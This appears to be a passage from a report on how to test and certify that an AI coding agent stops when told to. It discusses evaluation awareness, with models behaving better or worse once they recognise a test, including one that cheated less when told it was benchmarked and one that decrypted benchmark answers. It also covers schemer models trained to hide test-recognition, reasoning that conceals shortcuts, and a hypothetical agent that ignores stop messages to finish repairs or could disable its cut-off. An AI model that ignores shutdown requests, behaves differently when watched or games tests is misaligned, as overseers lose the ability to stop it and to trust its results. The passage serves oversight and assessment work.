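### Recognising a test and acting on it

A system's ability to recognise tests distorts the results only if it behaves differently when it recognises one. Suppose B recognises 90 per cent of its tests and always stops in those, but ignores 20 per cent of all other stop messages. Its measured failure rate would be 2 per cent, but its failure rate at work would be 20 per cent if it never mistook real work for a test. If B ignored 20 per cent of stop messages whether or not it recognised a test, the measured rate would be correct.

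The clearest way to separate the two is to change what the model believes about the situation and measure its behaviour again. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the results tentative because the work took a couple of days and this comparison used a single environment. They still suggest that evaluators should not assume a new version will react to tests as the old one did.

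Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs of a web-search benchmark in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the benchmark's answers.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. The agents had to decide how to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what happened with Volkswagen's cars.

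Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but their success rates rose substantially when they were told the correct objective and fell when they were told an incorrect one. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. B's supplier could argue from this that if B mistook the stop test for a test of its repair skills, it might finish the repair in the test but stop when told to in real use. The supplier would need records of real stops to support this.

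Researchers can also suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test, a technique called steering. Anthropic tried this on Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of that work, reports that the model then cooperated more with misuse, with limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. This is mildly reassuring about responses to stop commands, although B's failure to stop probably has more to do with finishing its work than with self-preservation.

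These results suggest that the effect of recognising a test depends on the model and the behaviour, but none of them measures responses to ordinary stop requests. cheema makes a related criticism, that Anthropic's 43 per cent figure covers cases in which awareness shaped a choice, but Anthropic says little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model safer.

An assessor could measure the effect for B by sending the same stop message in three versions of a session. The first would have no added text, the second would tell B that the session is a benchmark, and the third would also tell B that the benchmark measures whether agents stop when told to. If B's failure rate falls in the third version, B can behave better when told what is being tested, so the original test is reliable only if B could not infer its purpose. If the rates are equal, B may be consistent, or it may have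 inferred the purpose in all three versions.

### Realistic tests and unannounced checks

More realistic tests give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. For stop requests, this means using real sessions, copying the wording of real stop messages and sending many of them late in the session. Some signs are hard to remove. Li and colleagues deleted up to nine messages from the end of real conversations and had another model rewrite them, but the original writer's style still affected how much the conversation looked like an evaluation.

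A small set of scenarios can also become useless once a model can recognise them. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explains why it did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. The model often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to show what it would do in a real emergency. Anthropic was right to withhold the full results, and a certifier should be equally willing to report that a test produced no usable evidence.

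An unannounced check while B is in use avoids much of this problem. An operator could send B stop messages at random moments during ordinary repairs, through the usual channel and with the usual signature. B would have nothing artificial to recognise, since the operator really would want it to stop. The assessor would then check the repository for anything B wrote after the messages. A drill at a fixed time would be much weaker because B could prepare for it, just as workers can restore a machine guard before a start-up test.

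Drills interrupt useful work and cover only situations that arise in ordinary use. Nobody should endanger a payments system to find out whether B would stop in an emergency, so staged tests are still necessary for rare and dangerous cases. But even a few inexpensive drills can be informative. The West Virginia researchers needed only three cars to find a discrepancy that years of official tests had missed.

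### Comparing tests with use

The road study was persuasive because the same cars had also been through the laboratory test. An assessor can make the same comparison for B by calculating how often it writes anything after a stop message, both in the test and in the logs of real work. A large difference in either direction means the test is a poor guide to how B behaves in real work. OpenAI has begun tracking such a gap for its own safety evaluations.

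The two sets of cases must be comparable. If most real stop messages arrive late in a repair and most test messages arrive early, B's rates will differ even if it never recognises a test. The assessor should therefore match the messages by timing, wording and type of task. Any remaining difference could come from B recognising tests or from something the assessor failed to match. As with the cars, the assessor can find a problem this way before anyone can explain it.

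This method works only after customers have started using the product, and someone has to keep the logs and let the assessor read them. It is therefore better suited to renewing a certificate than to issuing the first one. For a first certificate, the supplier could run B in a trial with a few customers.

### Reasoning and internal activity

Reading a model's written reasoning is easy and sometimes decisive. If B writes that a stop message is probably a test and that it should therefore comply, the assessor has good reason to distrust the result. The absence of such remarks is much weaker evidence that the result can be trusted. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) studied models trained to behave differently depending on oversight. On an outside benchmark, these models raised the possibility of a test least often, in 0 to 1 per cent of episodes, compared with 6 to 23 per cent for the original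 model and a comparison model.

Training could also hide the behaviour without removing it. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. An assessor who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would then wrongly conclude that the model was taking fewer of them.

A certifier should ask the developer of B's model whether any training rewarded or penalised the content of its reasoning, including by accident. If it did, or if the developer does not know, the certifier should give almost no weight to omissions from the reasoning.

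An assessor can use interpretability to look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so. The assessor would suppress the internal activity associated with being tested and repeat the stop trials. If B then stopped less often, its clean record would have depended partly on recognising the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a check of this approach on a model trained to add type hints (short notes on the kind of data a program uses) in evaluations but not in deployment. Steering the model towards deployment made it add fewer type hints.

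A negative result would be harder to interpret. The tools might have missed the relevant activity, or suppressed too little of it to change B's behaviour. Steering can also alter more than the researchers intend, so interpreting a rise in failures requires a comparison run in which they suppress something unrelated.

Access is the more immediate obstacle. An outside assessor can read B's logs and send it stop messages, but usually cannot examine or alter the internal activity of a closed commercial model. The developer would have to run these trials or give the assessor enough access to run them.

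## How far a clean test record supports a certificate

Suppose the developer of B's model grants all the access an assessor wants, and B stops in every trial, say twenty out of twenty. The certifier still has to decide what it can conclude from that record. A clean record never rules out some rate of failure, but a short calculation shows how high that rate could be.

### The bound from a clean record

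If an agent ignores each genuine stop request with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n stops in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for large n the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this a bound at 95 per cent confidence, because an agent with a failure rate above it would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty. The probability that the true rate is below the bound is not necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

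Twenty clean trials give an upper bound of 13.9 per cent on the rate of ignored stops. Even if the messages in B's acceptance test had arrived at random moments, the result would have been compatible with B ignoring about one stop in seven. An assessor needs 299 clean trials to rule out a rate above 1 per cent, and 2,995 to rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the assessor counts every attempt. An agent that ignores 5 per cent of stop messages passes a twenty-trial test 36 per cent of the time. If its supplier can make trivial changes and retest it twice, the agent has a 74 per cent chance of passing at least once. The certifier should therefore fix the number of trials in advance and list any failed attempts on the certificate.

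### Three thousand replies from fifty sessions

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a clean record across about 3,000 replies in the developer sessions that Biyani and colleagues replayed. Treating those replies as independent gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on its failure rate in such sessions.

The replies came from only 50 sessions. Each session supplied about sixty replies, from six wordings at ten positions, and these shared a task, a codebase and much of the same conversation. If something about the session causes non-compliance, sixty replies from one session provide little more evidence than one. Fifty independent trials with no failures give an upper bound of 5.8 per cent on the rate of non-compliance.

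| What the assessor treats as independent | Number | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Sessions | 50 | 5.8% |
| Code repositories | 42 | 6.9% |
| Wordings of the request | 6 | 39% |

The last row is harsh, because the researchers chose the six wordings to represent different situations rather than drawing them at random. It is still a good reason not to certify that an agent will stop "however the operator words it".

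The best figure for Gemini probably lies between the first two rows. If ρ is the correlation between replies from the same session, 3,000 replies are equivalent to about 3,000 / (1 + 59ρ) independent ones. A record without failures can't be used to estimate ρ, but other results in the study allow a rough estimate. In the command-line tasks without signature checks, Fable 5's interval for non-compliance ran from 17.3 to 29.3 per cent, about a quarter wider than 300 independent replies would give. That implies a ρ of about 0.12. At that value, Gemini's replies would be equivalent to about 370 independent ones, and the bound would be 0.8 per cent.

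That estimate draws on a different model and benchmark, so it should not appear on a certificate. The 5.8 per cent bound is safer because it holds for any correlation within sessions. An assessor who wants a lower bound needs more sessions. Sending one message in each of 3,000 sessions requires the same number of replies as sending 60 in each of 50, and it supports the 0.1 per cent bound.

Biyani and colleagues calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling whole tasks or sessions. When the data contain no failures, neither does any resample, so the interval shrinks to zero. They caution that this interval does not establish zero risk, so a certifier should not copy it.

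Any of these bounds covers only the kinds of request the assessor sampled. In the developer sessions, the requests arrived between 10 and 90 per cent of the way through the recording, so Gemini's clean record contains no evidence about the last tenth, where B's habit would appear. If a share w of real requests falls outside the tested range and b is the bound inside it, the overall failure rate could be as high as

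w + (1 − w) × b.

With w = 0.1 and b = 0.001, that is 10.1 per cent. Further trials inside the tested range could lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### A hundred ignored stops a year

A low failure rate can still mean many ignored stop requests. If a coding service receives 100,000 stop requests a year, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means 100 are ignored, or about two a week. A rate of 5.8 per cent means 5,800 are ignored, or about sixteen a day. These are the highest numbers that the test record leaves plausible, and the real ones may be much lower.

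Whether 100 ignored stops are acceptable depends on their consequences. For B, they might mean 100 unwanted changes that a developer reverses in a few minutes. For an agent that issues refunds, they could mean 100 payments that nobody can recover. A certificate should therefore state the bound next to the expected number of requests.

### Failure on demand

Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for chemical plants also have to estimate how often a stop will fail. Their main standard, IEC 61508, covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly. For a rarely needed function, the standard's measure is the average probability of failure on demand.

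Consider a shutdown valve that stays open for years. It may seize without anyone noticing until somebody tests it or needs it. If such hidden faults arise at a constant rate λ, the probability that the valve has seized t hours after its last test is about λt. This rises from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, T hours later, so the average is

λT/2.

If the valve's fault rate λ is one per million hours and the plant tests the valve once a year (T = 8,760 hours), the average probability that it fails on demand is 0.0044, or about one failure in 230 demands. Testing every month reduces this to 0.00037, or about one in 2,700.

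IEC 61508 groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels. The last column of the table applies the zero-failure bound to them.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Clean independent trials needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 299 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 29,956 |

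To qualify for a level, equipment must have a low enough probability of failure and also meet the standard's requirements for its design and for how its developers work. The standard treats software faults as systematic, meaning that they come from design mistakes rather than wear, so it prescribes development and testing methods for software instead of a fault rate λ.

The table also applies only to functions that people need no more than once a year. For a service with 100,000 stop requests, the standard would instead limit dangerous failures per hour, and even level 1 requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours. A hundred ignored stops a year is one every 88 hours, which would be more than a thousand times the level 1 limit if all of them were dangerous.

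The formula λT/2 rests on two assumptions that B does not meet. One is that faults appear over time, whereas B had its habit on the first day. The other is that a test reveals any fault that is present, whereas a stop message sent early in a repair does not reveal what B does with a late one. Engineers have a version for imperfect tests. If a test reveals a share c of the faults and the others remain until someone replaces the equipment after L hours, the average is

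c × λT/2 + (1 − c) × λL/2.

For a failure that occurs only outside tests, c is zero and the test interval T drops out of the formula. Suppose B's supplier tests the stop every day instead of every year. With the valve's fault rate, λT/2 falls from 0.0044 to 0.000012, which is within the range for level 4, but B still ignores as many late stop messages as before. If B ignores a share u of real requests, its probability of failure on demand is u, however often the supplier tests it. This also applies to an agent that behaves well because it recognises the test. An assessor can still use the formula for parts whose failures have nothing to do with B, such as a relay that cuts the server's power.

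### The limits of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined whether testing can demonstrate the reliability required of systems such as flight controls, for which a typical limit is one failure in a billion hours. Observing a single failure at that rate would take about 114,000 years on one computer, or more than eleven years on 10,000 computers. They also concluded that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the faults developers have already found and fixed, still need too much testing.

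Most buyers of B would accept a much higher failure rate than an airline would, and an automated test could run 3,000 separate sessions. Butler and Finelli's other argument matters more for B. Designers often add a second, separately written version of a program and multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both will fail, which is valid only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot establish this independence at very high levels of reliability.

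B's supplier might make a similar calculation. If the model ignores one stop message in 100 and an external cut-off fails once in 230 demands, multiplying the rates gives a joint failure rate of one in 23,000. The permissions check justifies this multiplication if it shows that B can't reach the cut-off. If B can reach it, B may disable it in the same sessions in which it ignores the message, and the true rate could be close to one in 100.

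In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini showed how little a clean record predicts about a longer period. If an assessor has no strong expectations beforehand, a system that has run without failure for some time has only about an even chance of running equally long again without one. For separate stop requests, if every failure rate is equally likely at the outset, the chance that the next m requests all succeed after n successes is

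(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After B's twenty clean trials, the chance that the next twenty will also be clean is 51 per cent. After 3,000 clean and independent trials, a service with 100,000 requests a year has about a 3 per cent chance of completing the year without an ignored stop. An assessor with good grounds to expect a low failure rate would calculate a higher chance, but those grounds must come from outside the test.

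Littlewood and Strigini considered several such sources, including experience with similar products and the quality of the development process, and found none sufficient for the most demanding systems. For B, the best additional evidence is the harness code, which an assessor can inspect.

### A certificate for B

Suppose B's supplier changes the harness so that, when it receives a correctly signed stop message, it lets the current write finish, withdraws B's tools and cancels any checks B has started on the test service. A buyer asks for a certificate against this requirement: in each of B's five operating states, a correctly signed stop message must, within ten seconds, end all activity that B has started.

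In the inspection, the assessor finds a working stop at every listed site, and B's account has no permission to alter any of the stops. The assessor then sends 300 signed messages, 60 in each of the five states, each in a separate session. All activity ends within ten seconds every time. The bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent if real messages are spread evenly over the states, but 4.9 per cent for any one state. Operators often stop B because a repair is going wrong, so the certificate should give the 4.9 per cent figure.

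To test for non-resistance, the assessor repeats the 300 trials on a copy of B with the cut-off disabled, so that the outcome depends on the model. The copy stops in 291 trials. In the other nine, it carries on writing to finish a repair. These nine make up 15 per cent of the trials in which it was finishing a repair. In 60 further conversations with an operator who is deciding whether to stop it, the copy gives no false warnings and makes no threats.

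The system meets the requirement because of its cut-off. The model does not reliably stop by itself, and the certifier has to tell the buyer this in the certificate.

| Claim | Wording that the evidence permits | Wording to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| An override exists | "On the date of inspection, the system had a stop at each listed site. The agent's account had no permission to change any of them." | "The agent can always be stopped." |
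| The override works | "The stop ended all activity within ten seconds in 300 of 300 trials, 60 in each listed state. For any one state, this is compatible with a failure rate of up to 4.9 per cent." | "The stop is 100 per cent reliable." |
| The system does not resist | "With the cut-off disabled, the model continued working in 9 of 60 trials while finishing a repair, and in none of 240 others. The buyer must rely on the cut-off." | "The agent accepts shutdown" or "The agent is non-resistant." |

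If the copy had stopped in all 300 trials, the certifier could have written that the assessor observed no resistance in trials of the listed kinds. "Does not resist" would still be too strong, since it covers requests that nobody tested. For example, Biyani and colleagues note that their tests can show whether an agent resists in order to finish an assigned task, but not whether it would resist in pursuit of goals it acquired in training.

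A certifier should also not borrow terms from other fields. "Meets safety integrity level 2" would be false even though 300 clean trials correspond to that level's upper limit, because nobody has checked the other requirements of IEC 61508. Saying that B "complies with Article 14" would cover duties that these trials did not examine, such as enabling people to understand the system's limitations.

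To support the three statements, the certificate needs to describe exactly what the assessor tested: the versions of the model and harness, the system prompt, the tools, the permissions and the authorised operators. It should also identify the one agreed exception, that the current write may finish, and who paid for the assessment.

### When the certificate stops being valid

A mechanical guard stays the same until someone alters it, but the supplier of a coding agent may change the model, the prompt or the tools every few weeks. Each change leaves some of the statements on the certificate unsupported.

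| Event | What lapses | What the assessor repeats |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | All statements about the model's behaviour | Every trial with the cut-off disabled, and a sample with it enabled |
| New tool or credential | Statements about sites and stopping time | The permissions check, and timed stops for that tool |
| New version of the harness | Statements that the stop exists and works | The inspection and the 300 trials |
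| New system prompt | All statements about the model's behaviour | Every trial with the cut-off disabled |
| Someone changes permissions or switches off approvals | The whole certificate, until someone restores the setting | The permissions check |
| An ignored stop in real use | The whole certificate, until the assessor finds the cause | Whatever the cause affects |

The first row is strict because even two models from one developer can respond very differently to the same stop request, as Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 did. If another company hosts the model, the contract should require that company to keep the version fixed or announce any change. Otherwise the supplier may not know that its certificate has lapsed.

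A certificate also needs an end date, because some changes happen gradually. Customers may give B longer and longer jobs, for example, until the assessor's sessions no longer resemble theirs. Unannounced drills can support renewal. If an operator stops B during ordinary work 50 times a month and it halts every time, the record after six months supports a bound of 1 per cent. The count has to start again with each new model. A supplier that changes models every two months collects at most 100 clean drills per model, so its bound never falls below about 3 per cent.

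Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. A substantial modification is either a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or a change to the system's intended purpose. Replacing B's model could easily qualify. But a supplier might write "future model versions" into its original plan and then argue that it had foreseen every replacement. A private certifier should not accept this argument, because planning a replacement does not show how the new model will respond to a stop message.

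The Act also lets notified bodies, the independent organisations that EU countries designate to assess products, issue certificates that last up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four years for other high-risk systems. That would be far too long for the statement about B's model.

### Who may assess

For most high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, such as recruitment or credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself, and no outsider has to test the stop button. Under this procedure, called internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process, then signs a declaration of conformity.

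Biometric systems are an exception. Their providers may use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, they need a notified body. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery, providers follow that law's procedure, which often involves a notified body too.

Under the AI Act's procedure, a notified body can demand further tests or run them itself if the provider's are not good enough. It can also get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable ways of checking conformity have proved insufficient. B would probably not be a high-risk system, so its certificate would be voluntary, and the assessor would have only the powers set out in its contract.

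Buyers may also see a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. To issue one, an auditor examines a company's AI policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. B's supplier could earn this certificate with a sound procedure for testing stops and recording the failures. The certificate would be accurate even while B was ignoring late stop messages, because it covers the company's management and not the product's behaviour.

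### Evaluators inside the developers

None of these routes normally gives an assessor much access inside the company that trained B's model, but two developers have recently granted partial access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began to receive employee-like access at Anthropic in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees work there with company equipment, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

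On 16 November, OpenAI followed with agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them and the protocols they work under). Its terms had been more restrictive in June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

The evaluators have described their new terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further conditions. METR set out its publication rights at Anthropic in its first report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

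| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
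| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and the effect on the conclusions |

Redaction can limit what readers can check even when the developer has no veto, as in METR's report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of keeping useful information from other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are but have to trust METR's judgement on those points. A certifier who relies on such a report should mark every statement that rests on redacted evidence.

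Conversations with employees are another weak point. Apollo may not publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The objection is serious for anyone assessing an override, because an engineer's complaint to a colleague that an agent kept working after a stop message may be the earliest evidence of a habit like B's and might never reach a formal record.

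Evaluators also differ in their independence. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. In ISO/IEC terms, its work would be closer to a first-party assessment than to a certification.

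None of these teams is certifying an override. Apollo's work comes nearest, because it will examine whether training rewards models for subverting controls and whether models have tried to do so during OpenAI's internal use. Reassuring results would be useful evidence about B's model, but they would not cover B's own prompt, tools and harness. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

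A certifier could still ask an embedded team to run the steering trials that an outside assessor usually cannot. The certifier could supply the recorded sessions and the scoring rule, and the team could report the number of ignored stops. The developer would have to agree beforehand not to redact that number.
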